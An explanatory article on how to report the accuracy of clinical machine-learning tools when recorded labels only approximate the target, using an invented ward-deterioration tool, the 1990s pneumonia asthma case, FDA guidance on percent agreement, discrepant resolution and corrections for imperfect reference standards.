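# Reporting the accuracy of clinical machine-learning tools when labels only approximate the target

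## Labels, targets and what an accuracy figure measures

A clinical machine-learning tool is a computer program that uses patterns in the records of earlier patients to estimate something about a patient, such as whether a mole is cancerous or how likely the patient is to die. Hospitals use such tools to help diagnose patients, plan treatment and allocate beds. Developers usually publish an accuracy figure, which they calculate by comparing the tool's output with *labels*. These are recorded values such as biopsy results, diagnosis codes or deaths.

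Labels only approximate what the clinician wants to know. A biopsy can miss a cancer. A death record shows who died under the treatment they received, while a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know who would die without it. A tool's predictions can therefore match its labels closely and still mislead the person using it. Researchers disagree about how developers should report this.

Part of the problem is that machine-learning researchers and clinicians use "accuracy" and "bias" differently. The philosopher Eran Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, points out that machine-learning researchers treat the two as separate properties, so a model can be both highly accurate and deeply biased. Clinicians take both words from medical measurement, where a biased blood test is by definition inaccurate.

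### Training, testing and the two-by-two table

Developers build most of these tools by supervised learning. They assemble the records of past patients, each with features (age, blood pressure, laboratory results) and a label, and split them at random into a training set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the training labels closely. The developers then run the model on the test set and count how often its output matches the label. Testing on separate records helps detect overfitting, where a model reproduces quirks of the training records that do not recur in new patients. It does not detect a fault that the training and test labels share.

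The ward tool, an invented example, flags patients on ordinary hospital wards who are likely to deteriorate. Staff want to know who would deteriorate under ordinary ward care, so that they can watch those patients more closely or move them. Whether a patient would deteriorate under that care is the *target variable*, which is what the decision maker wants to know about the patient, as the decision maker would define it. No hospital database has a field for this, so the developers instead use a recorded transfer to intensive care or a recorded death within seven days as the label. They test the tool on 1,000 patients.

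| | Label positive | Label negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, here 160/200, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 720/800, or 90%. Overall *agreement* counts both kinds of match, here (160 + 720)/1,000, or 88%. All three figures compare the ward tool with the label. They are its sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for deterioration itself only if the label is right for every patient.

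Overall agreement can make a tool look better than it is, even when the labels are perfect. A ward tool that never flagged anybody would score 80%, because 800 of the labels are negative. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tested many sets of if–then rules on 4,352 pneumonia patients. The set with the highest overall accuracy, 89.9%, classed nearly 99% of patients as low risk and identified only 29 of the 451 who died. Clinicians on the project wanted about 99% of "low risk" classifications to be correct, and a rule set that achieved this had an overall accuracy of 44.6%.

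The choice of measure matters a great deal, but all the usual measures, including the more elaborate ones, are calculated from how often the output matches the label. Tal uses the term "label-matching conception" for the view that a model is accurate to the extent that it reproduces the labels in a reliable and representative data set.

### From target variable to recorded data

*Operationalisation* is the choice of something recordable to stand in for the target variable. Tal describes it as a chain that runs from the target variable to the intended label, then to the actual label, and finally to the recorded data. The *intended label* is the label a data set would hold if people collected the data without error from a representative population. The actual label is the one that the real process of gathering evidence produced. A different error can enter at each link.

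| Link | Error | Example with the ward tool |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable to intended label | Target specification bias | A nurse spots early signs, the team steps up treatment and the patient recovers on the ward. The label is negative, though the patient would have deteriorated under ordinary care. |
| Intended label to actual label | Label bias | A patient goes home on day three and dies there on day five, and the hospital never learns of it. |
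| Actual label to recorded data | Data acquisition error | A clerk enters the wrong date for a transfer, which puts it outside the seven days. |

Tal uses "label bias" broadly, to cover both diagnostic tests that miss the disease and unrepresentative samples, such as one with far more men than women. The *label–target gap* is the whole difference between the labels and the target variable, whatever its cause. Better record-keeping and sampling shrink the part of the gap that comes from the lower two links. They don't close the gap for the patient whom the nurse rescued, because that patient's record is already correct.

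A patient's outcome depends on both the patient's condition and the care they get. Care varies with the condition, since staff treat people differently according to symptoms, age and medical history. It also varies because some patients refuse treatment and some groups have less access to it. A physician comparing patients wants to know how each would fare under the same care. This is a *counterfactual target*, one whose definition refers to circumstances that did not all occur.

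Diagnostic labels have the same problem, because who gets a test, and when, also depends on the patient. In Tal's example, Black patients in the United States typically receive a skin cancer diagnosis at a later stage, so a collection of biopsy results may contain too few early cancers from Black patients even if every result is correct. A clinician wants to know what diagnosis a patient would have received if diagnostic practice had been equally reliable for everyone.

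This problem differs from the more familiar one that Tal calls "proxy bias", a term he reserves for cases where the label and the target are different properties, as when developers use the cost of a patient's care to stand in for how ill the patient is. The ward tool's label is arguably closer to its target, since deterioration often leads to transfer or death, but it was recorded under the wrong conditions, on wards where staff were already intervening. Developers can often cure proxy bias by picking a better label, at least in principle, but no label would fully cure the ward tool's problem, because nobody can record what would have happened to a patient in circumstances that never arose. Tal concedes that one could call every label a proxy, but argues that doing so would hide this difference in remedies.

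### The pneumonia models of the 1990s

Tal's main example is a real study from the mid-1990s, in which researchers in Pittsburgh set out to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than a hospital stay and usually more comfortable. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The label was death in hospital within 60 days, and about 11% of the patients died. These labels were relatively sound. Patients who transferred to another hospital counted as alive, so the records probably missed some later deaths, but Tal sees no reason to suspect that anyone miscounted deaths, and miscounting did not cause the study's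 problem.

The most accurate model was a neural network, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.86. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity as the threshold for flagging a patient changes. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can be high even if every probability the model produces is too high.

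*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares the network's 0.86 with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. Those two numbers match results on a second data set, for which *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used a wider label covering death, a severe complication or certain admissions to intensive care. More than half of the patients with such an outcome in the test set did not die. On the mortality data, logistic regression reached 0.843 and the network was only about 0.02 ahead, so the network's score there was also roughly 0.86.

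Meanwhile, a program that learns if–then rules was running on the same kind of data, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying. Rich Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls showing the rule to the project's doctors. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and seek care sooner. Doctors then tend to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, and treat them aggressively. This care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. A tool that used the pattern to decide who could stay at home would have turned away patients whose low death rate depended on hospital care.

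That explanation rests on the doctors' judgement, and nobody could ethically test it by withholding care from asthmatics. The database held only admitted patients, so the same pattern could also arise if doctors admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia as a precaution. Which explanation is right hardly matters for the decision at hand, because under either one the death rate of asthmatics in hospital is a poor guide to what would happen to them at home.

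Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumed a hospital patient with a very low probability of death would also have a very low probability of death at home. They explained that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data but would be unethical. The assumption probably fails for patients with asthma, and no one could detect this from the reported error rates.

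In the 2005 study, the network's apparent safety depends heavily on an assumption of this kind. At the threshold the researchers examined, the network would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The network looks at least as safe and sends more people home. But 132 of its 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues had to assume that they would have done equally well at home.

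The team did not use the neural network on patients. They could not see inside it, but reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network had found it too. They could have fixed that problem, for instance by removing the asthma feature, but Caruana and colleagues explain that the team worried the network might have learned other patterns that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but let them correct the weight by hand. Two decades later, a newer and more readable type of model, with an AUC of 0.857 on the mortality data, reproduced the asthma pattern and found two more: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed protective. Caruana and colleagues suspect that both have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

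Caruana concludes that people should be able to read a model before they rely on it. In a short summary of the 2023 paper, Tal replies that the problem is one of accuracy, which affects readable and unreadable models alike, although it is commonly mistaken for one of transparency. The logistic regression supports Tal's view because it was readable and had the same flaw. Readability helped the team find the error, but the error lay in what they had scored the models against. Raising the risk scores of asthmatics to a safe level would tend to lower a model's AUC, so somebody choosing between the two versions by AUC alone would pick the dangerous one, because asthmatics in the test set died less often.

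One could object that a model of actual deaths is accurate at its task, which was never to predict deaths under different conditions. This objection has some merit. Caruana notes that the uncorrected model would suit an insurer who needs to know how many patients will actually survive. Tal responds that the objection confuses the intended label with the target variable, and for the admission decision this seems right.

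It leaves the target rather loosely specified, though. Tal defines the target as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care, whereas the 1997 study needed the risk of death at home. These are different quantities, since everyone could receive the same excellent care in hospital, and the size of the gap between label and target will differ between them.

### What a confidence interval covers

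Developers often attach a confidence interval to an accuracy figure, and a reader might take this to cover the label–target gap. It does not. The ward tool's 88% comes from 1,000 patients, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different number. The usual 95% interval for that variation is

$$0.88 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{1000}} \approx 0.88 \pm 0.02,$$

or 86% to 90%. (For sensitivity, which depends on only 200 patients, the margin is about 5.5 points.) If the developers repeated the whole test many times on fresh samples from the same population, with labels produced in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run rate of agreement with the label. With 100,000 patients the margin shrinks to 0.2 points. The estimate is then a very precise estimate of agreement with the label.

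Now suppose that the label and the target differ for 50 of the 1,000 patients. If the tool matched the label in all 50 of those cases, it was wrong about the target each time, and its accuracy against the target is 83%. If it disagreed with the label in all 50, it was right about the target each time, and its accuracy is 93%. In general, for a yes-or-no target,

$$|\text{accuracy against the target} - \text{agreement with the label}| \le d,$$

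where $d$ is the share of patients whose label differs from the target. Testing 100,000 patients from the same wards leaves $d$ at 5%, so the range is still about ten points wide.

The range extends in both directions, whereas Tal writes that label-matching overestimates accuracy from the decision maker's point of view. That is plausible in the pneumonia case, because the models had learned the pattern that separated label from target, but it need not hold everywhere. When the ward tool flags a patient whom staff then rescue, the patient is counted as a false alarm in the two-by-two table, even though the tool's prediction about the target was correct. With enough such patients, 88% would be an underestimate.

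In the pneumonia study, Cooper and colleagues found that the network's error rate stopped improving noticeably beyond about 3,000 training patients, and concluded that more records of the same kind were unlikely to help. Tal argues that more data from the same hospital would not have exposed the asthma problem, because asthmatics would have received the same special treatment in the new records. The data actually came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and still showed the pattern, which strengthens Tal's point. In measurement science this is a systematic error, one that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements.

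Tal goes further, claiming that target specification bias tends to become more pronounced as data quality improves. This is probably because random recording errors weaken every association in the data, so cleaning the records strengthens the misleading associations as well as the useful ones. In Pittsburgh, explaining the rule required doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics, which was not in the data set.

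### Five views on what to report

The ward tool's developers therefore have a figure of 88%, a sampling margin of 2 points and a label–target gap of unknown size. There are five main views on what they should do about the gap:

- They should report the 88% as agreement with a named *reference standard*, the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and claim nothing more.
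- They should treat the label as an imperfect test with error rates of its own, and correct the tool's sensitivity and specificity for those errors mathematically.
- They should report accuracy against the decision maker's target, with an uncertainty margin that includes the gap, as Tal proposes.
- They should state the counterfactual exactly, for example that every patient stays on ordinary ward care for seven days, and use causal inference to estimate how the tool would perform under it.
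- They should find a label closer to the target, or else measure directly whether patients do better when staff use the tool.

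## Reporting agreement with a named reference standard

Reporting only agreement is attractive mainly because an outsider can check every number by counting recorded events. Anyone with the ward tool's test records can count the 160 flagged patients among the 200 with a positive label and get the same 80%. If two developers test their tools on the same patients against the same labels, a hospital can also compare the tools without making assumptions about which labels are wrong.

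The rival views all depend on an assumption about something nobody observed, such as the label's error rates or how patients would have fared under different care. These assumptions can be hard to test. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives the example of latent-class models, which infer each patient's unseen true state from several imperfect tests. Two such models can fit the same data equally well but produce very different sensitivities. A developer could therefore choose the model that makes the tool look more accurate. Reporting how often the tool matches the reference standard leaves less room for choice.

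### The FDA's 2007 guidance

The FDA wrote this guidance for makers of tests that give a yes-or-no result, which would include the ward tool's flag. Its recommendations are not binding, and they are separate from what the FDA and the EU now require of AI tools. The guidance defines diagnostic accuracy as the extent to which a new test agrees with the reference standard. The standard can be one test or a combination of methods, including patient follow-up, but it must not use the new test's result. Which method counts as the best available depends on opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators.

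This comes close to the label-matching conception that Tal criticises. But the FDA also lists error in the reference standard as a source of bias, and a standard can only be wrong relative to some truth beyond it. So the guidance defines accuracy as agreement with the standard, but its warning about bias only makes sense if accuracy means more than that. The FDA deals with this by asking makers to consult it if the standard is wrong for more than a negligible share of patients.

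What a maker should report depends on whether a reference standard exists:

| Situation | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| A reference standard is available | Use it, and report sensitivity and specificity. |
| A standard is available, but using it on everyone is impractical | Use it on some of the patients, such as a random sample, and adjust the estimates for those left out. |
| No standard is available, but experts could construct one | Have a panel set clinical criteria independently of the new test's results, and describe the criteria to users. |
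| No standard is available and nobody can construct one | Report agreement with some other method. |

That other method is often called the comparator. Suppose that the new test and the comparator are both positive for $a$ patients and both negative for $d$. Only the new test is positive for $b$ patients, and only the comparator for $c$. Then

$$\text{positive percent agreement} = \frac{a}{a+c}, \qquad \text{negative percent agreement} = \frac{d}{b+d}.$$

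Positive and negative percent agreement are calculated with the same formulas as sensitivity and specificity. The FDA uses different names because the comparator may be wrong, so the results don't estimate how often the test is right. It asks makers to publish the two-by-two table, a description of the comparator, and both percentages with confidence intervals. They should leave out predictive values, such as the share of positive results that are correct, because nobody knows which patients have the condition.

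Makers should also state how they calculated agreement, because the result depends on which test's positives are the denominator. In one of the FDA's examples, both tests are positive in 40 cases, which is 91% of the comparator's 44 positives but 89% of the new test's 45.

The FDA discourages makers from reporting overall agreement by itself. In another of its examples, two tests each agree with the comparator on 552 of 572 patients, but one has a positive percent agreement of 68% and the other 98%. Cohen's kappa, which rescales overall agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, does not solve the problem, because it also depends on how common the condition is. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, describes a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the same figures as the ward tool's. When 20% of patients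 have the condition, overall agreement is 88% and kappa is 0.65. When 10% have it, agreement rises to 89% and kappa falls to 0.53.

### Discrepant resolution

The FDA advises against *discrepant resolution*, in which investigators run a third test, the resolver, on the patients for whom a new test and a comparator disagree, and then change the comparator's results wherever the resolver contradicts them. The FDA advises against this even when the resolver is a reference standard, and shows why with a hypothetical study of 220 patients.

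| New test | Comparator | Patients | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test and the comparator agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. The investigators retest only the nine patients on whom they disagree, shown in the middle rows. The resolver matches the new test in eight of those cases, so the investigators change eight of the comparator's results, and agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. Sensitivity calculated from the revised table would be 45/46, or 98%. The true sensitivity is 86%, because the new test found 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition.

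The error comes from the 211 patients whom nobody retested. Both tests were wrong about seven of them, missing the condition in six. Retesting only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but never the reverse, so the revised agreement figure cannot go down. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would improve it. With nine disagreements, agreement would rise to about 98% on average.

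The ward tool's developers would have a legitimate reason to try this, because some of their 80 false alarms are patients who would have deteriorated if staff had not stepped in. Suppose an expert panel could recognise such patients from their notes, and it reviews all 120 mismatches. It finds 30 such patients among the false alarms and confirms the 40 misses, so the revised sensitivity is 190/230, or 83%. Now suppose the panel also reviews a random tenth of the patients for whom the tool and label agreed. It confirms all 16 of the flagged patients it sees, but finds that 2 of the 72 unflagged ones would have deteriorated. Those 2 represent about 20 in the full group, so the estimate falls to 190/250, or 76%. Reviewing some of the agreements makes a valid estimate possible, although a sample this small would leave it very uncertain.

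Some studies of AI still use this practice. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026) had endoscopists read videos of the bowel with and without an AI model. They counted a finding as correct if both readings contained it, and a third endoscopist ruled on the rest. Across the resulting 1,550 lesions, sensitivity was 98.8% with the model and 86.4% without it. The total excludes any lesion that both readings missed. If the two readings missed lesions independently, their counts imply that only about three were left out, but a lesion that is hard to see in one reading is probably hard to see in the other. Including the shared misses would lower both sensitivities by the same proportion, so leaving them out casts more doubt on the 98.8% than on the finding that the model helped.

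Investigators can examine disagreements with the reference standard without changing the performance figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes the results of extra tests on samples with mismatched results, but calculates performance from the original data.

The FDA also objects to comparators that use the new test's own output, since these tend to favour that test. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026), the reference standard for the AI's sensitivity was the final diagnosis by a pathologist working with that AI. The study does state this, so a reader can discount the result.

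### How much the choice of comparator matters

Agreement figures can change a lot when only the comparator changes, which is a good reason to name it. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (2026) compares an algorithm that looks for prolonged seizures in brain recordings with the majority view of expert reviewers. The algorithm's sensitivity was 87.5% against the majority view of the full panel, and it ranged from 75% to 100% when the researchers left out one reviewer at a time. Those majorities found seizures in only three to eight recordings, so a single recording could shift the sensitivity by 12 points or more.

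The choice of reference standard can also affect whether a tool appears to help. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an imperfect AI model. The students' accuracy against the public data set's labels rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help, a statistically significant gain. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant. Effects are harder to detect with fewer images, so the second result does not show that the help was useless. But the model was trained on labels from the same source as the public ones, so a student who copied its mistakes could be marked correct against the public labels.

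*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes scoring an AI system against the range of expert opinions instead of a single reference. The score would still measure agreement with those opinions.

### Agreement with a future reader

A hospital that buys a tool will use it alongside its own specialists, who did not take part in the test. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) therefore estimates how often an AI system would agree with a qualified reader who has not yet seen the images. It does not estimate whether either would be right.

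The data cover 1,144 selected nuclei from breast-cancer slides belonging to five patients. HoVer-Net, an existing AI system, had either detected each nucleus or not. Five readers had examined the same images under two conditions, first without suggestions from an algorithm and later with them. The suggestions came from a different system, so the study does not test whether HoVer-Net helps readers. The estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, is

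$$\theta_c = P(A_i = Y_{i,r^*,c} \mid i \text{ is in the selected set}),$$

where $A_i$ is HoVer-Net's decision on nucleus $i$ and $Y_{i,r^*,c}$ is the response of a future reader $r^*$ under condition $c$. Olayinka fits a statistical model of how readers differ from each other and from one image to the next. The model then generates new readers from that distribution, and Olayinka averages their agreement with HoVer-Net.

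Among the five actual readers, average agreement was 0.5466 without suggestions and 0.5473 with them. Of the 5,188 reader–nucleus pairs with a response under both conditions, 1,018 (19.62%) switched between agreeing and disagreeing with HoVer-Net. In 515 of these pairs the reader agreed only when shown suggestions, and in 503 only when not shown them, so the switches nearly cancelled out in the average. The suggestions may not have caused all of the switches, because the readers always worked without them first and people are not perfectly consistent.

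Agreement also depended on whether HoVer-Net had detected a nucleus. Without suggestions, readers agreed with it at 87% of the locations where it had detected one but at only 19% of those where it had not, which means they reported a nucleus at about four-fifths of the locations it left unmarked. With the readers' calls as the denominator, as the FDA recommends, the same counts give a positive percent agreement of about 54% and a negative percent agreement of about 57%. Readers reported a nucleus at 83% of all locations, so a program that marked every location would have agreed with them far more often than HoVer-Net did.

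The estimated agreement for a future reader depends heavily on the model. A model fitted to the readers' responses alone estimates agreement without suggestions at 0.528 (95% interval 0.522 to 0.535). Assuming that some nuclei are easier for both readers and the AI raises the estimate to 0.579 (0.567 to 0.591). Olayinka then varied how strongly the AI's decisions and the readers' responses were linked beyond what the model explained, and separately left out one slide at a time. The estimates in these checks ranged from about 0.41 to 0.65, a spread many times wider than either interval.

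The difference between the two conditions was much steadier, staying within about one percentage point of zero. But in simulations where the link between AI and readers differed between conditions, neither model's intervals ever contained the true difference.

These results qualify the claim that agreement needs no assumptions. Agreement with the five readers on these 1,144 nuclei can be counted directly, but estimating agreement with pathologists in general requires assumptions about people who did not take part. Here, the choice of assumptions mattered more than the sampling error.

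### The ward tool's result in this form

Recorded transfers and deaths are not the best available way to establish who would deteriorate under ordinary care, or at least no medical community has declared them so. Under the FDA's rule the developers should therefore avoid "sensitivity" and "specificity". Their report could read:

> In 1,000 ward patients, we compared the tool's flags with hospital records of transfer to intensive care or death within seven days. The tool flagged 160 of the 200 patients with such a record (positive percent agreement 80%, 95% interval 74% to 85%) and left 720 of the 800 without one unflagged (negative percent agreement 90%, 95% interval 88% to 92%). Staff treated patients as usual, and the records may omit deaths after discharge, so these figures do not show how often the tool identifies patients who would deteriorate under ordinary ward care.

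The two-by-two table would accompany this. The developers can avoid the rule by defining the condition as "transfer or death within seven days". The records then become a very good reference standard, and the 80% can be reported as a sensitivity. The FDA allows target conditions as broad as any health state that should prompt clinical action, so it matters a great deal whether the stated condition is the one that staff care about.

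### Two methods can agree and both be wrong

The main weakness of agreement measures, as the FDA itself notes, is that agreement does not establish correctness. In its 220-patient example, the two tests shared seven errors. Shared errors can be far more common when a tool learns from the same source as its labels. *False Confidence* (2026) describes a model that outlines neck bones on 76 images. Its overlap score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.897 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against a related model's outlines. Both models had trained partly on the same expert labels and made similar mistakes.

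The pneumonia models and their labels were misleading about patients with asthma in the same way, so correcting a model would tend to lower its score against those labels. According to the FDA, poor agreement can mean that the new test is worse than the comparator or better, and no statistical method can determine which from the comparison alone.

Agreement also depends on how common the condition is. The FDA quadruples the number of people without the condition in its 220-patient example and keeps the sensitivity and specificity of both tests the same. Positive percent agreement falls from 91% to 77%. The comparator now wrongly flags 16 healthy people instead of 4, and the new test correctly calls 12 of those 16 negative, but these results count as misses. A hospital can still use agreement to rank two tools on the same patients, but comparing figures from different hospitals is much riskier.

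Checking a random sample of agreements, as in the ward example above, would reveal some shared errors. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend this for AI systems that grade medical notes written by other AI systems. They suggest hiding the grading system's verdict from the people checking it. However, the check needs a reviewer who is more accurate than the label, and if one existed, the developers could have used that reviewer as the standard for at least some patients.

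### Does careful naming work?

The other common objection is that people will read agreement as correctness regardless of any caveats. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) observes that 94% accuracy against labels that depend on who did the labelling does not mean the outputs match clinical reality 94% of the time. Defenders of agreement reply that this calls for better names, because a figure reported as "positive percent agreement with transfer records" gives readers no grounds to think it measures anything more.

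Covid tests are a practical check on this reply, since the vocabulary was more than a decade old by then. Abbott (2020) announced in August that its rapid antigen test had a "demonstrated sensitivity of 97.1%" and a specificity of 98.5%. Abbott's product card labels the same numbers "Sensitivity (PPA)" and "Specificity (NPA)", using the abbreviations for positive and negative percent agreement. The trade press repeated the announcement, and RAPS's *Rapid standalone COVID antigen test nabs EUA* attributes a "sensitivity of 97.1%" to the company. That October, Abbott described another test as showing "100% positive agreement (sensitivity)".

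Scientists also treated sensitivity and positive percent agreement as the same thing. *Clinical Evaluation of BD Veritor SARS-CoV-2 and Flu A+B Assay* gives the FDA's criterion for "test sensitivity" as at least 80% positive percent agreement with a laboratory PCR test. This probably did limited harm, because PCR indicates infection much more reliably than a transfer record indicates deterioration.

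These few documents show that the distinction can disappear before the figure reaches the clinician, sometimes in the maker's own announcement. They cannot show how often this happens, or whether clinicians who see the correct term understand it. The distinction is easy to lose because the formulas are identical. An impressive name can also mislead. Baltay and colleagues call their panel's grades the "Platinum Standard", although the panel's agreement before discussion had a kappa of only 0.18 on the full grading scale. The name suggests that these grades are better than the public labels, although Baltay and colleagues explain that they do not claim this.

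A nurse deciding whether to act on a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to deteriorate, and even a perfectly named reference standard doesn't provide that. In the table, 160 of the 240 flagged patients (67%) have a positive label. The FDA's rule rightly stops the developers from presenting this figure as the chance of deterioration, but it gives them no other number to report.

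## Correcting accuracy for errors in the labels

The ward tool's developers could report an accuracy figure for deterioration itself if they knew how often the label was wrong. Statisticians have worked on this kind of correction since at least the 1960s, for diagnostic tests that researchers had to judge against other imperfect tests. Their methods treat the label as a second test with its own sensitivity and specificity, and calculate how the tool would have scored without the label's errors. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, an editorial (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026), calls unreliable labels perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning and asks developers to model the uncertainty explicitly.

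Suppose the ward tool's label has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for the target. It is then positive for 90% of the patients who would deteriorate under ordinary care. It is also positive for 5% of those who would not, such as patients who went to intensive care as a precaution. Write $Y=1$ for a patient who would deteriorate, $L=1$ for a positive label and $T=1$ for a flag from the tool. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the label's sensitivity and specificity, and $\pi$ the true prevalence. Positive labels come from both groups of patients, so

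$$P(L=1) = s_1\pi + (1-s_0)(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{P(L=1)+s_0-1}{s_1+s_0-1} = \frac{0.20+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1} \approx 17.6\%.$$

The label marks 20% of patients as positive, so it slightly overstates how common deterioration is. The expected numbers among the 1,000 patients, rounded to one decimal place, are:

| | Would deteriorate | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label positive | 158.8 | 41.2 | 200 |
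| Label negative | 17.6 | 782.4 | 800 |
| Total | 176.5 | 823.5 | 1,000 |

The label is wrong for 41.2 + 17.6 patients, or 5.9% of them.

### How far label errors can move the figure

The tool can be right about a patient in two ways. It can match a label that is correct, or it can contradict a label that is wrong. Let $m$ be the tool's agreement with the label, $d$ the share of patients with a wrong label, and $w$ the share of those wrong labels that the tool repeats. The first group makes up $m - dw$ of all patients and the second $d(1-w)$, so

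$$\text{accuracy against the target} = m + d(1-2w).$$

Since $w$ must be between 0 and 1, accuracy can differ from agreement by at most $d$, which is the bound given earlier. For the ward tool, this puts accuracy between 82.1% and 93.9%. The upper limit is actually 93.6%, because accuracy could reach 93.9% only if the tool repeated none of the label's errors. It would have had to leave all 41.2 patients with false positive labels unflagged, but it left only 40 patients with positive labels unflagged.

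The two-by-two table gives $m$, and the label's error rates give $d$. Neither gives $w$, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible ranges for sensitivity and specificity in this situation. For the ward tool, sensitivity is between 67.3% and 100%, and specificity is between 85.3% and 92.3%. The two rise and fall together because the total number of flagged patients is fixed at 240, so each additional flagged patient who was truly deteriorating means one fewer false alarm.

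### The correction under conditional independence

To get a single number, the developers need an assumption about $w$. The usual one is *conditional independence*: among patients with the same true state, the tool's errors are unrelated to the label's errors. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_0$ be the tool's true sensitivity and specificity. Then

$$P(T=1, L=1) = \pi\theta_1 s_1 + (1-\pi)(1-\theta_0)(1-s_0),$$
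$$P(T=1) = \pi\theta_1 + (1-\pi)(1-\theta_0).$$

Multiplying the second line by $1-s_0$ and subtracting it from the first removes $\theta_0$. Rearranging what remains, and repeating the steps for specificity, gives

$$\theta_1 = \frac{P(T=1,L=1)-(1-s_0)P(T=1)}{P(L=1)-(1-s_0)} = \frac{0.16-0.05\times0.24}{0.20-0.05} \approx 98.7\%,$$

$$\theta_0 = \frac{P(T=0,L=0)-(1-s_1)P(T=0)}{P(L=0)-(1-s_1)} = \frac{0.72-0.10\times0.76}{0.80-0.10} = 92.0\%.$$

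Weighting these by the true prevalence gives an accuracy of 93.2%. The correction lowers the estimated share of patients the tool misses from one in five to about one in 75. The tool's corrected sensitivity is also higher than the label's. This is possible in principle, but a developer who treats the label as the truth could never discover it.

The result implies that about 38 of the 40 unflagged patients with a positive label would not have deteriorated, and that the tool was therefore right to leave them unflagged. A panel could check this by reading the patients' notes, and might well disagree. In the earlier example of discrepant resolution, the panel confirmed all 40 as misses. If that happened here, with the same label error rates, accuracy could be no higher than 85.6%, and the developers would have to drop the independence assumption.

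The corrected sensitivity also depends heavily on the label's specificity. A label specificity of 97% would give a corrected sensitivity of 89.9%, and 96% would give 94.0%. At 94% the formula gives 104%, which is impossible and means that an assumption is wrong or that chance has distorted the counts. Even if the developers knew the label's error rates exactly, the correction would magnify sampling error, increasing the 95% margin of error on sensitivity from about 5.5 percentage points to about 8.

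### Why a trained tool may repeat the label's errors

Conditional independence is most plausible for errors that have nothing to do with the patient, such as a clerk's typing mistake. It is much less plausible for errors that depend on the patient's features, because the tool learned from labels containing the same errors. For a patient with features $x$, a well-trained model estimates the chance of a positive label,

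$$P(L=1\mid x) = s_1(x)\,P(Y=1\mid x) + \bigl(1-s_0(x)\bigr)\bigl(1-P(Y=1\mid x)\bigr).$$

If the label's error rates are the same for everybody, a model trained on the labels still ranks patients correctly by their risk of deteriorating. If the rates vary with $x$, the model learns that variation too. Suppose frail patients often go home to die and the hospital never records their deaths. Their labels are negative, so the model learns that frailty lowers risk and stops flagging these patients. The test labels miss the same deaths, so each failure to flag one of these patients counts as a correct prediction. The pneumonia models learned that asthma lowers risk in much the same way, although their labels recorded outcomes correctly.

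This table shows how much it matters for the ward tool:

| Share of label errors that the tool repeats | Accuracy against the target |
|---|---|
| 2% (the fewest possible) | 93.6% |
| 6% (conditional independence) | 93.2% |
| 25% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 88.0% |
| 75% | 85.1% |
| 100% | 82.1% |

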